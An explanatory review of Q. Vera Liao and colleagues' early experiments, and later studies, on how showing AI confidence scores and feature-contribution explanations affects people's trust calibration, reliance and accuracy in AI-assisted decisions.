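# Q. Vera Liao's early studies of explanations, confidence and trust in AI

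## The research and what it means to calibrate trust

In 2019 and 2020, Q. Vera Liao and colleagues at IBM Research and two universities published three papers on what people do when they are told how confident an AI system is in a prediction, or why it made that prediction. Many researchers had recommended giving people one or both kinds of information, hoping they would follow a system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. The three papers report experiments relevant to that hope, with participants recruited from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

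Liao works in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computer systems and how to design them to suit people. After a doctorate at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, she joined IBM's T.J. Watson Research Center, where her work contributed to products such as AI Explainability 360, according to the AI podcast The Gradient. She later moved to Microsoft Research, and Michigan Engineering (2025) announced her appointment as an associate professor at the University of Michigan. Liao is the second author of all three papers. Jonathan Dodge of Oregon State University led *Explaining Models* (2019), which studies whether people judge a model's predictions to be fair. Yunfeng Zhang of IBM led *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), which studies decisions that people make with an AI's help. Bhavya Ghai of Stony Brook University led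 *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020), which studies people who teach a model, and Liao was its corresponding author. Zhang and Rachel Bellamy, also of IBM, worked on all three.

### Confidence and explanation

The software in these studies is a classifier, a program that learns from past examples to sort new cases into categories. In the basic setting, the classifier makes a prediction and a person sees it before making the final decision. A bank might use a classifier to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan, but let the loan officer disagree. The officer and the classifier can do better together than the classifier alone only if the officer overrules it in the right cases. Knowing the classifier's overall accuracy does little to help the officer find those cases, because that figure is the same for every applicant.

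A confidence score is the probability that a model assigns to its own prediction, and it varies from case to case. An email filter, for example, might mark a message as spam with a score of 95%. The score is useful only if it reflects how often the model is right. If it is well-calibrated, predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Similarly, a weather forecaster is well-calibrated if it rains on about 80 of every 100 days given an 80% chance of rain. Some kinds of classifier produce scores that are far from the true frequencies, but Zhang and colleagues checked their own models and found a close match.

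Even a well-calibrated score can be useless for deciding when to overrule the software. A program that is right in 75% of cases could attach a score of 75% to every prediction. The scores would match its accuracy, but the user would not know which predictions to doubt.

A local explanation describes why a model made one particular prediction. Ghai and colleagues give the example of a model that diagnoses a cold because the patient is sneezing. A global explanation describes how a model works across all cases. For the same model, it might list how heavily each symptom counts for or against a cold for every patient.

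Zhang's and Ghai's teams both presented local explanations as bar charts. Each bar showed a feature contribution, the amount by which one attribute of a case raises or lowers the prediction. Such a chart might help people spot mistakes. When a model is unsure, perhaps no attribute contributes strongly, and a person who sees no strong reason for the prediction becomes wary. The person has to infer the uncertainty from the chart, whereas a confidence score gives it directly. Zhang and colleagues knew of no earlier experiment that had tested whether explanations help in this way in AI-assisted decisions.

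### Raising trust and calibrating it

Trust calibration means matching people's trust in an AI to its reliability, so that they rely on it when it is likely to be right and not when it is likely to be wrong. (A model's confidence scores can also be "well calibrated", but trust calibration concerns the person using them.) Zhang and colleagues distinguish this goal sharply from enhancing trust, which was the aim of much of the earlier work on explanations.

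Suppose an AI is right in 75 of 100 cases, and two users, Ana and Ben, each accept 60% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. After the designers change the display, Ana accepts 80% of each, while Ben accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Ana trusts the AI more than before, but she still accepts its wrong answers as often as its right ones. Only Ben's trust is better calibrated, because he now has some sense of the AI's error boundary, the line between the cases it tends to get right and those it tends to get wrong.

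Counting acceptances would hide this, because Ana accepts 80 of the 100 answers and Ben accepts 75, so she looks like the greater success. Accuracy can also mislead. If each case has only two possible answers, so that rejecting a wrong one always yields the right one, both users began with 55 correct decisions out of 100. Ben rises to 85, but Ana also improves, to 65, because she now follows a mostly reliable adviser more often.

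Zhang and colleagues made this criticism of an earlier experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, in which people tried to detect deception with an AI's help. The AI was right 87% of the time, compared with 51% for unaided people, so almost anything that made participants more willing to accept its advice would also make them more accurate. Participants became more willing to accept both correct and incorrect predictions.

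Participants in a more recent experiment were in a position much like Ana's. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right on 75% of trials. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, each with a written explanation. People accepted right advice 67.8% of the time with the plain display and 77.4% with the fullest one. They also accepted wrong advice more often with the fullest display, 64.6% of the time compared with 56.2%. Their accuracy was still higher with the fullest display, at 66.9% compared with 61.8%. The figures for wrong advice are less certain because they come from a quarter of the trials, and the differences in them among the four displays tested could be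 due to chance. There was no sign, though, that the richer displays helped people tell good advice from bad.

### Trust as an attitude, reliance as behaviour

So far "trust" has stood for what people do. Many researchers now use the word for an attitude, which they measure by asking people about it, and call the behaviour of adopting an AI's output "reliance". People can rely on an AI without trusting it. Someone may doubt a machine translation, for example, but use it anyway because checking it would take an hour. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025), which Liao co-authored, lists saving time and reducing workload among the reasons for relying on a system that have little to do with trust. In interviews and think-aloud sessions reported in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more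 than AI but relied more on the AI. Such evidence shows that trust and reliance can differ, but not how often they do.

Zhang and colleagues measured behaviour. They cited earlier studies suggesting that people's stated trust may be a poor guide to whether they act on it, and argued that the action is what ultimately matters in assisted decisions. They called the result "trust", though the stricter term is "reliance".

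On each trial, the participant made a prediction alone, then saw the information about the AI and chose whose prediction to submit. The study measured switch percentage, which is how often people chose the AI's prediction over their own when the two differed. It also measured agreement percentage, which is how often a person's final answer matched the AI's, including cases where they agreed from the start.

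A participant might complete 40 trials, disagree with the AI in 12 of them and switch to its answer in 6. The switch percentage would be 6 out of 12, or 50%. The final answer would match the AI's in those 6 trials and in the 28 where they initially agreed, so agreement would be 34 out of 40, or 85%. If the participant had ignored the AI completely, agreement would still have been 70%. Zhang and colleagues therefore considered switch percentage, which counts only deliberate changes of mind, the stricter measure.

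In some conditions of their first experiment, participants had to decide whether to delegate the decision to the AI without seeing its prediction. Switch percentage in these conditions means the share of all trials that participants delegated. It is not quite comparable to switch percentage in the conditions that showed the prediction, because people who delegate without seeing it will sometimes hand over a case on which the AI would have agreed with them anyway.

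### What the two percentages miss

Neither percentage measures whether the advice people accepted was correct. Suppose that in the 12 disagreements above the AI was right 6 times and the participant was right the other 6. A participant who switched in exactly the 6 cases where the AI was right would get all 12 correct, while one who switched in exactly the 6 where it was wrong would get none. Both would score 50% for switching and 85% for agreement. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that if an AI is right two-thirds of the time and a person follows it two-thirds of the time, the person's accuracy over the whole task can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which advice they follow.

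Later experiments, among them *Adjust for Trust* (2025) and *Beyond AI advice* (2026), also look only at cases where the person and the AI initially disagree, as Zhang's team did, but split those cases by whether the AI was correct. This separates overreliance (accepting an AI's output when it is wrong) from its opposite, rejecting the output when it is right.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that tried to make this kind of separation. Eight also reported agreement and eight reported switching, but the reviewers concluded that neither figure shows whether reliance was appropriate. About half the studies used a newer pair of measures. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they start out wrong and the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their own answer when they start out right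 and the AI is wrong. Of the two imaginary participants above, who scored the same on the older measures, one would score 100% on both newer measures and the other would score 0% on both.

Zhang and colleagues took account of this problem by testing whether switching rose with the model's confidence, rather than relying on a single overall percentage. Because that confidence was well-calibrated, a rise would mean that people relied on the AI more where it was more often right. The test is reasonable but indirect, because a confidence score of 90% describes all the predictions made at that level. Among the few that a person disputes, the AI may well be right less than 90% of the time, particularly if the person knows something the model does not.

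Both percentages also depend on the AI giving one definite answer, which a classifier with two possible outputs does but a chatbot often does not. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a user may accept a chatbot's argument but reject its recommendation, or the reverse, and it is then unclear whether the user has relied on the chatbot.

### Three levels of calibration

The three papers share an interest in whether people respond to differences in quality, but the differences lie at separate levels.

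Zhang and colleagues studied trust in individual predictions, where a person has to tell a single model's more reliable predictions from its less reliable ones. This is the distinction that matters to a loan officer deciding on a particular application.

Ghai and colleagues had participants teach a model by judging cases selected because its predictions for them were uncertain. Each participant worked with one model that had barely begun training and another near the end of its training, then answered an eight-item questionnaire about trusting the model enough to deploy it. Trust was well calibrated if participants reported less of it for the early model than for the late one. The questionnaire measured attitudes, so even a clear result would not show what the same people would do with any single prediction.

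In the study by Dodge and colleagues, the relevant quality was fairness. Participants saw predictions about whether criminal defendants would reoffend and rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the software had made each prediction fairly. Some participants saw the original model, which was trained on records with a known racial bias, and others saw a model trained on data processed to reduce that bias. Every participant judged some race-dependent cases, in which changing only the defendant's recorded race would change the original model's prediction, and some that were not race-dependent. (Dodge and colleagues call this race-dependence "disparate impact".) Calibration in this study means giving lower ratings to the less fair model and to the race-dependent cases. It does not involve reliance, because participants did not have to decide whether to follow the software.

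A person can calibrate their trust well at one level and poorly at another. Someone teaching a model might correctly notice that its accuracy has improved from 55% to 80%, and trust it more as a result, but still accept every prediction it makes, including the one in five that is wrong.

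## What showing the AI's confidence changed

In the first of their two experiments, Zhang and colleagues expected people who saw the AI's confidence score to rely on the AI more when its confidence was higher, and so to make more accurate final decisions. People who saw the score did rely on the AI more when its confidence was higher, but their decisions were no more accurate than those of people who didn't see it.

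### The income prediction task

The 72 participants judged whether people in a 1994 census dataset earned more than $50,000 a year. The dataset describes 48,842 people by 14 attributes, and participants saw the eight most useful for prediction: age, sex, race, marital status, years of education, type of employer, occupation and weekly hours.

Online workers are unlikely to have experience with this task, so the researchers helped them. A "chance" number beside each attribute showed how many people in ten with that attribute earned above the threshold. For one 50-year-old executive, the number was 4 for age and 5 for occupation. Participants still had to combine eight such numbers into one judgment. To help them practice, the researchers gave them 20 cases and showed them the person's real income category and the AI's prediction after each.

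Participants then completed 40 scored cases, choosing in each between their own answer and the AI's. After each case they learned whether they and the AI had been right. A correct final answer earned them 5 cents and a wrong one cost them 2 cents, on top of a base payment of $3.

The AI's confidence ranged from 50% to 100%, because a model choosing between two answers picks the more likely one. The researchers divided this range into five equal bands and drew eight cases from each. Participants therefore saw many more low-confidence cases than a random sample would contain, which lowered the AI's accuracy from 84% on ordinary test data to 75%.

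The experiment varied three things. Half the participants saw the AI's confidence and were told that the model was "correct N times out of 10" on similar individuals. This was worded as a frequency because earlier research suggested that people understand frequencies better than probabilities. Half saw the AI's prediction before choosing, while the others had to decide whether to delegate the case without seeing it. Half worked with a model trained without marital status, the most important attribute. They knew that the model lacked it, and the display marked it as extra information for them. Each of the eight combinations had nine participants, but the main comparison was between the 36 people who saw the confidence score and the 36 who did not.

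### More reliance on confident predictions

Participants who saw the confidence score chose the AI's answer more often overall (F(1,64) = 4.64, p = .035). The evidence is fairly modest, since a difference at least this large would arise about 3.5% of the time if the score had no effect.

The evidence is much stronger that showing the score changed which predictions people relied on. When participants could see the score, they switched to the AI's answer more often if its confidence was high. Otherwise, they switched at about the same rate whether the AI was nearly certain or close to guessing. This interaction between showing the score and the AI's confidence level was large (F(4,256) = 15.8, p < .001).

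Most of the change came from cases where the AI's confidence was above 80%. Between 50% and 80%, people who saw the confidence score behaved much like those who didn't, although they seemed to rely on the AI slightly less when its confidence was below 60%. Seeing the score mainly made people more willing to accept high-confidence predictions and did little to make them reject low-confidence ones.

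The pattern was the same when participants had to delegate without seeing the prediction, which makes the result more convincing because switch percentage then covered all eight cases in each confidence band. When the prediction was visible, switch percentage counted only disagreements, which were rare in the high-confidence bands, so one person's figure for a band could depend on one or two cases. Agreement percentage also rose more steeply with confidence when the score was visible, though the effect was weaker (F(4,256) = 3.82, p = .005).

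### Why decisions were no more accurate

Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, compared with 75% for the AI. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in final accuracy between people who saw the AI's confidence score and those who didn't. The average bonus of $1.16 gives a rough estimate of overall accuracy. If it covered only the 40 scored cases, participants averaged 28 correct answers, or 70%, which is better than they did alone but worse than the AI.

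Part of the explanation is that people seldom disagreed with the AI when it was confident, so switching to its answer more often in those cases could not raise accuracy much. Suppose a participant disagrees with the AI in 4 of the 16 cases above 80% confidence, and the AI is right in 3 of those 4. If she switches in three of them instead of two, without knowing in which ones the AI is right, she gains half a correct answer on average. That is little more than one percentage point over 40 cases, which an experiment of this size could easily fail to detect.

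People had more room to improve on the AI in low-confidence cases, but only if they were more accurate than it in those cases. Suppose the AI is right in 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95% of cases in the five confidence bands. The bands are equal in size, so a person who always follows the AI will be right 75% of the time. If someone who scores 70% in each of the two lowest bands overrides the AI there and follows it elsewhere, her accuracy is (70 + 70 + 75 + 85 + 95) / 5 = 79%. She would improve on the AI even if she were less accurate than it overall.

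The participants were less accurate than the AI at every confidence level, although the gap was smaller at the low levels. A person who is right 52% of the time at the lowest level loses accuracy by overriding an AI that is right 55% of the time, however well she understands the confidence score. On these averages, the best policy was to follow the AI every time, which doesn't require a confidence score.

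Zhang and colleagues suggested that the error boundaries of the people and the AI were largely aligned, meaning that both tended to go wrong on the same cases. The design made this likely. Half the participants saw the same attributes as the model, the other half saw only one more, and the chance numbers came from the model's training data. A person with complementary knowledge could help with cases that are hard for the model, as a loan officer might if they knew that an applicant's employer was about to close. The researchers offered this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it by varying how far the errors overlapped.

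Withholding marital status from the model gave participants information that it lacked, but only reduced its accuracy from 84% to 83%, presumably because the other attributes carry much of the same information. Participants relied on the models with and without marital status to a similar extent (p = .792), which was sensible given how close the two were in accuracy.

A later experiment shows that a confidence score can improve decisions when it separates right answers from wrong ones more sharply. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked 110 people to judge which of four colours had the most dots in a moving display. Each person worked with one of five simulated assistants. Four of the assistants were right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this as the chance that a randomly chosen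 right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. At 0.5 the scores don't help tell the two apart, and at 1 they separate them perfectly.

As this value rose from 0.5 to 0.76, 0.89 and 0.99, people's final accuracy rose from 67% to 69%, 73% and 78%. The fifth assistant was right only 55% of the time but had a value of 0.99, and people working with it also reached 78%. Participants working alone were right 55% of the time on average, but they could still beat the better assistants by overriding answers that were almost sure to be wrong.

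The five bands in the income example would score about 0.71 on the same measure. People also have less to gain from overriding the model in that example, because a well-calibrated model with two possible answers is right at least half the time, even when its confidence is lowest.

### When the confidence score is misleading

Zhang and colleagues used a well-calibrated model, but many systems are overconfident or underconfident. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studied the effects of such miscalibration in two experiments, each with 126 people. (Liao co-authored the 2025 version, *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision Efficacy*.) Participants decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, with help from an AI. The AI was always 70% accurate, but its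 average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

In the first experiment, participants received no feedback on whether answers were correct. In the second, they learned at the start whether the AI was underconfident, well-calibrated or overconfident, and received feedback during ten practice cases. The 2024 version gives these results:

| AI's average confidence | Recognised the miscalibration, unaided | Recognised it, with warning and feedback | Accuracy gain from AI, unaided | Accuracy gain, with warning and feedback |
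|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 29% | 76% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% (well-calibrated) | – | – | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 26% | 74% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

Without help, people recognised miscalibration no better than by guessing among the three possible descriptions. They relied too much on the overconfident AI and too little on the underconfident one. Li and colleagues report that the rate of following wrong advice ("misuse") was 41% with the overconfident AI and 28% with the well-calibrated one. The rate of failing to use correct advice ("disuse") was 83% with the underconfident AI and 73% with the well-calibrated one.

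The warning and feedback helped people recognise the problem but did not make their decisions significantly more accurate. Misuse of the overconfident AI fell to 32%, but disuse rose from 73% to 80%. People had become more sceptical of its predictions as well as its confidence scores, although the predictions were still 70% accurate, slightly better than the 65% that people achieved alone. The wording of the warning about overconfidence may have contributed, because its example was an AI that shows 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one.

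People may also keep following confidence labels that give them almost no useful information. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and a simulated AI that was right on half of them. Fifteen of the AI's answers came with a label of high or low confidence. Eight labels were helpful, with high confidence on a right answer or low confidence on a wrong one, and seven were misleading. Seeing the AI's answer and label raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with helpful labels and by 2 points on those with misleading labels.

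Fregosi and colleagues call the helpful labels "calibrated", but not in the usual sense, because even a well-calibrated AI is sometimes wrong when its confidence is high. The 20-point gain therefore shows how strongly people respond to confidence, but it is not an estimate of how much realistic calibration would help.

Correcting confidence scores may have little effect if they were not far wrong to begin with. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), Nizri, Azaria and colleagues tested this with rain forecasts shown to 150 people and loan predictions shown to 175. Recalibration reduced the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy to less than 1 percentage point, from about 9 for rain and about 6 for loans. People's decisions tracked the recalibrated predictions about as closely as the original ones, and they reported similar trust in both.

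Participants' decisions followed the predictions more closely when the researchers also adjusted the numbers for the way people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, people tend to treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. If people treat 90% as though it were 80%, the corrected system would display 90% when the true probability is 80%. The method deliberately makes the displayed number inaccurate, and closer agreement with the predictions does not show that the decisions were better.

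### Learning from experience

People can learn to correct for a misleading confidence score if they find out straight away when the AI is wrong. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI's answers were right, using only its stated confidence, and gave them feedback after each of 50 cases. With an overconfident AI, people's accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten cases to 87% in the last ten. With an underconfident AI, it rose from 62% to 88%.

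The researchers modelled this learning with the equation log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c)), where c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the participant's estimate of the chance that the AI is right. The value b represents the participant's general trust in the AI, and w is the weight they give to its confidence. Both b and w change after each case, by an amount that depends on how far the estimate was from the outcome.

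With the overconfident AI, average b fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while w rose from roughly 0.5 to nearly 3. These values imply that a typical participant at first expected the AI to be right whenever its confidence was above about 25%. By the end, that cut-off had risen to about 66%, compared with the best cut-off of 75%.

Learning was harder when higher confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be wrong. In that condition, 44% of participants failed to reach 60% accuracy in the last 20 cases, compared with fewer than 15% in the other conditions. The easier conditions were unusually favourable to learning. The scores separated right from wrong answers so well that someone using them perfectly could have been correct 97% of the time, and participants had no opinion of their own to weigh against the AI's. Outside the study, feedback can be slower and less complete. A loan officer, for example,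 may wait years to learn whether a loan was repaid, and never learns what would have happened to the applicants she rejected.

Seeing an AI's confidence may also change how confident people are in their own judgment. This would make it harder to decide when to overrule the AI, because people need to compare its chance of being right with their own. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), Li, Yang and colleagues, including Liao, studied this in 270 people using the same census task. Participants judged 40 cases alone, then 40 with an AI whose confidence averaged 80.4%, then another 40 alone.

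In the second stage, participants' average confidence in their own answers moved closer to the AI's, even though they rated their confidence before seeing its prediction for each case. It stayed closer in the third stage, when they worked without the AI. Immediate feedback weakened the effect, and among participants who received it, the shift was no longer statistically significant by the third stage.

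Accuracy did not change, averaging about 64% across the three stages. Most participants were already overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its level made them more overconfident. In the first stage, more accurate participants tended to be slightly more confident (r = .17, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), but there was no reliable relationship in the later stages. Every group saw the AI's confidence in the second stage, so the experiment cannot show how much of the shift practice alone would have caused.

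*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that participants were also more confident in their individual decisions when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low, but only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Some of that difference could arise because questions on which the AI's certainty is high may also be easier for people.

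## What showing the AI's reasons changed

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues showed people the reasons for each prediction instead of its confidence score. People relied on the AI about as much when it was close to guessing as when it was nearly certain, and their decisions were no more accurate. But Ghai and colleagues found that when people were teaching a model, similar explanations helped them tell a poor model from a better one. Both studies were small, and they measured different kinds of trust.

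### How a bar chart can reveal uncertainty

Zhang's team calculated the feature contributions with the Shapley method, which is based on a way of dividing credit among players in a cooperative game. The method starts from the model's output for an average person and measures how the output changes as the actual person's attributes are filled in one at a time. The size of each change can depend on which attributes are already filled in, so the method averages over every possible order.

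Suppose a model uses only marital status and education, and its output for an average person is −1.0. Filling in marital status first moves the output to 0.4, a change of 1.4. Filling in education first moves it to −0.6, and adding marital status then moves it to 1.0, a change of 1.6. The contribution of marital status is the average of these two changes, 1.5. The same method gives education a contribution of 0.5. The starting value and the contributions add up to the final output: −1.0 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 1.0.

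In the experiment, orange bars stood for attributes that suggested an income above $50,000, and blue bars for those that suggested a lower one. A bar at the bottom showed the base chance, and it was light blue because a person with average attributes is unlikely to earn that much. The model predicted a high income if the orange bars were longer in total than the blue ones. If the two totals were nearly equal, its prediction was close to a guess.

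The table lists contributions in log-odds for two invented people, Carl and Dina. A total of 0 means a 50% chance of a high income, and a total of s means a chance of 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

| | Carl | Dina |
|---|---|---|
| Marital status | +1.6 | +1.6 |
| Occupation | +0.2 | +0.7 |
| Education | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Weekly hours | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Base chance | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Total | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| Model's confidence in a high income | 52% | 90% |

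The model makes the same prediction for both people, and marital status is the main reason in both cases. Someone who checks only whether the top reason makes sense will trust the two predictions equally. They have to compare the total length of the orange bars with that of the blue bars to see that the prediction for Carl is little better than a coin toss.

Zhang and colleagues suspected that their participants had read the charts in this way. Their paper includes two charts for low-confidence predictions. In both, marital status was the main reason for predicting a high income, as it would often be for confident predictions too. They also considered that the charts might have overloaded people with information, that some participants might have ignored the charts, and that the Shapley method might not reflect certainty faithfully. The experiment was not designed to separate these possibilities.

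### Nine people in each group

The researchers recruited nine new participants for this experiment and showed them all the AI's prediction, since they could have worked it out from the chart. The researchers compared them with two groups of nine from the first experiment, who had done the same task with the same model. One group had seen the confidence score, and the other, the baseline group, had seen only the prediction.

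People who saw the charts did not switch to the AI's answer significantly more or less often than the baseline group (p = .66), and their switching stayed roughly level as the AI's confidence rose. People who saw the confidence score switched more often when the AI was more confident, as in the full first experiment. The relationship between confidence and switching differed among the three groups (F(8,96) = 3.81, p < .001). Final accuracy did not differ significantly among them (p = .457), although it was, if anything, lower with the charts.

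With nine people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only very large differences. Zhang and colleagues do not give a power calculation, but by a standard one, a simple comparison of two groups this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.4 standard deviations. If people's switch percentages had a standard deviation of 20 points, the charts would have had to change the average by about 28 points for the experiment to have that chance. It would probably have missed an effect half that size, which would still matter in practice.

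The explanation group was also recruited separately, whereas the first experiment assigned people at random to see the confidence score or not. Any difference between the two sets of recruits could have hidden an effect of the charts or produced a false one.

One reported result looks too strong. Zhang and colleagues give p < .001 for the difference in overall switching between the confidence and explanation groups, but p = .028 for the test of all three groups together. With three groups of nine and an overall p of .028, no pair of groups can differ at a p below about .02 if both tests use the variation between participants. The follow-up test may have counted each participant's five confidence bands as five people. Correcting this would weaken the apparent advantage of the confidence score in overall switching, but would not make the result for explanations significant.

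Zhang and colleagues found no support for their two hypotheses that explanations would improve trust calibration and accuracy. They describe both hypotheses as rejected, which is too strong because their result cannot rule out a moderate benefit. The result does count against the idea that a popular kind of explanation will calibrate trust about as well as a confidence score does.

### Why explanations raised accuracy in an earlier experiment

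The result seems to conflict with Lai and Tan's deception-detection experiment, in which explanations made people more accurate. Zhang and colleagues attributed the difference to the much wider gap in ability between the AI and the people in that experiment.

Suppose people hand a random 50% of their cases to the AI, and an explanation raises that share to 70%. With Lai and Tan's figures (87% accuracy for the AI and 51% for unaided people), overall accuracy would rise from 69% to about 76%. With the figures from Zhang's first experiment (75% and 65%), it would rise only from 70% to 72%.

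An explanation that merely persuades can therefore look useful in one study and useless in another. The two experiments also used different tasks and explanations, so the gap in ability may not account for the whole difference.

### Explanations for people teaching a model

Ghai and colleagues studied active learning, a way of training a classifier with fewer labelled examples. A person labels the cases the current model is least certain about, rather than random ones, because those labels are likely to improve it the most. The program retrains the model after each answer and then selects the next case.

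The 36 participants judged whether people in the census data earned more than $80,000, roughly the original threshold adjusted for inflation. The early model began with two labelled cases and was 50–55% accurate. The late model had learned from 200 more, which the researchers labelled automatically with the correct answers, and was about 80% accurate. Each participant answered 20 questions for each model, in random order, without being told which model was better.

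Twelve participants simply labelled each case. Another 12 saw the model's prediction and judged whether it was correct. The remaining 12 also saw a bar chart of the five largest feature contributions and the base chance, and rated the model's reasoning. These are the average trust ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| What participants saw | Early model | Late model |
|---|---|---|
| Case only | 3.14 | 3.00 |
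| Case and prediction | 2.80 | 2.71 |
| Case, prediction and explanation | 2.42 | 2.99 |

The figure of 2.80 comes from an earlier version of the paper. Ghai's doctoral dissertation, *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023), which includes the study, gives 3.83. That is probably a misprint, because a fall in this group's trust from 3.83 to 2.71 would have made the contrast with the explanation group much larger than the marginal one reported in the earlier version (p = .08).

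Only the people who saw explanations trusted the late model more than the early one, by 0.57 points. Among people who saw only the cases, trust was 0.14 points lower for the late model. This difference between the groups matches the interaction the researchers estimated (0.70, p = .03). Explanations seem to have worked mainly by lowering trust in the poorer early model, since trust in the late model was almost the same in both groups.

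This comparison overstates what the explanations contributed, because people who saw only the cases never saw a prediction and so had little basis for judging either model. A fairer comparison is with people who saw predictions without explanations, but the evidence there is weaker (the p = .08 above). Participants with no experience of AI seemed to benefit most. Those who saw neither predictions nor explanations reported high trust that varied widely from person to person. But this result comes from splitting groups of 12 into smaller ones.

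Seeing an explanation with the model's prediction, rather than the prediction alone, made labels less accurate among participants who knew little about the task and more accurate among those who knew more (p = .03). Knowledge was measured by scores in 20 practice cases. When the less knowledgeable participants agreed with the model, they were also more likely to be agreeing with an error (p = .05). Ghai and colleagues suggest that the explanation anchored these participants' judgment to the model's. This did not measurably harm the models, which improved by similar amounts in all three conditions.

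Participants rated the model's reasoning higher when its prediction was correct than when it was wrong (p < .01). This may be because they gave low ratings to the reasoning behind predictions they already disagreed with, rather than because they could use the charts to judge individual predictions. Among the predictions they accepted, their ratings did not differ between correct and wrong ones. To prevent overreliance, an explanation would have to raise doubts in those cases.

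### How both results can be right

A model trained on very few cases is likely to base some predictions on absurd reasons, and a bar chart shows those reasons. One of Ghai's participants asked, "how is divorce a positive thing". Someone who sees several such reasons can conclude that the model is not ready, without knowing which predictions are wrong.

Zhang's participants worked with a fully trained model whose reasons were mostly sensible. They needed to notice that these reasons sometimes nearly cancelled out, as they do for Carl. That is harder than spotting an absurd reason, and Zhang and colleagues do not report telling them to add up the bars.

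The studies also differed in that Ghai's measured stated trust and Zhang's measured behaviour. Because active learning selects cases the model is uncertain about, Ghai's participants saw few confident predictions to compare with the uncertain ones. Ghai's study therefore could not have tested the kind of calibration that Zhang and colleagues were looking for.

### Larger studies of explanations and reliance

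Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, tested explanations on 300 people, a sample size chosen to give more than 80% power to detect a medium-sized effect. Half the participants predicted incomes from census data, and half predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. In each half, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw an AI's prediction, and 50 saw the prediction with an explanation. The explanation was a short rule naming the attributes that were enough to determine the prediction, whatever the values of the others.

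On the income task, people were more accurate with the AI's prediction than without it, but adding the explanation made no significant further difference (p = .28). On the reoffending task, neither the prediction nor the explanation had a detectable effect. Participants followed correct predictions more often than incorrect ones, so they could tell to some extent when the AI was wrong, but there was no evidence that explanations helped them do this. Only 4 of the 100 people who saw explanations were more accurate than the AI, compared with 10 of the 100 who saw predictions alone.

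This study is stronger evidence than Zhang's second experiment because it was much larger and included explanations from the start. It also shows why a study needs a group that sees only predictions. Alufaisan and colleagues point out that if they had compared explanations only with no AI at all, the explanations would have looked helpful on the income task, even though the prediction could account for most of the gain.

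*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) used a design closer to Zhang's. Its 283 participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, saw an AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Some saw no explanation, while others saw how much each feature contributed to the suggestion, shown as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or text.

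Unlike in Zhang's experiment, bar charts made people more likely to switch when the AI disagreed with them. The researchers describe switching as 4.9 times as likely, but the figure is a ratio of odds, which would raise a 30% chance of switching to about 68%. The estimate is very uncertain, and its 95% interval would put the raised chance anywhere from 34% to 90%. The researchers collected the bar-chart data in a later round than the data without explanations and used a different AI, so the comparison shares a weakness with Zhang's.

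People who switched to the AI's answer more often were not better at judging its advice. Across all conditions, people switched in 48% of disagreements where the AI was right and 34% of those where it was wrong. Participants with AI experience who saw bar charts switched slightly more often when the AI was wrong (59%) than when it was right (53%). Those without AI experience who saw text switched about equally often either way (73% and 77%). These breakdowns are descriptive, but Spillner and colleagues concluded that no type of explanation had helped people much in telling right advice from wrong.

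Many participants may hardly have read the explanations. The researchers hid an instruction in one of them, telling people to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those who were shown it didn't follow it. In all of those cases, the AI had agreed with the participant's first choice. People spent about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. If people stop reading once they see that the AI agrees, they can't use the explanation to catch a mistake they share with it.

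Explanations from large language models raise a related problem. Such a model usually supports its answer with details, but these need not describe how it arrived at the answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, a study that Liao co-authored, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional chatbot. Each person saw four correct and four incorrect answers, with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. The table shows how often people's final answers matched the chatbot's:

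| What came with the answer | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
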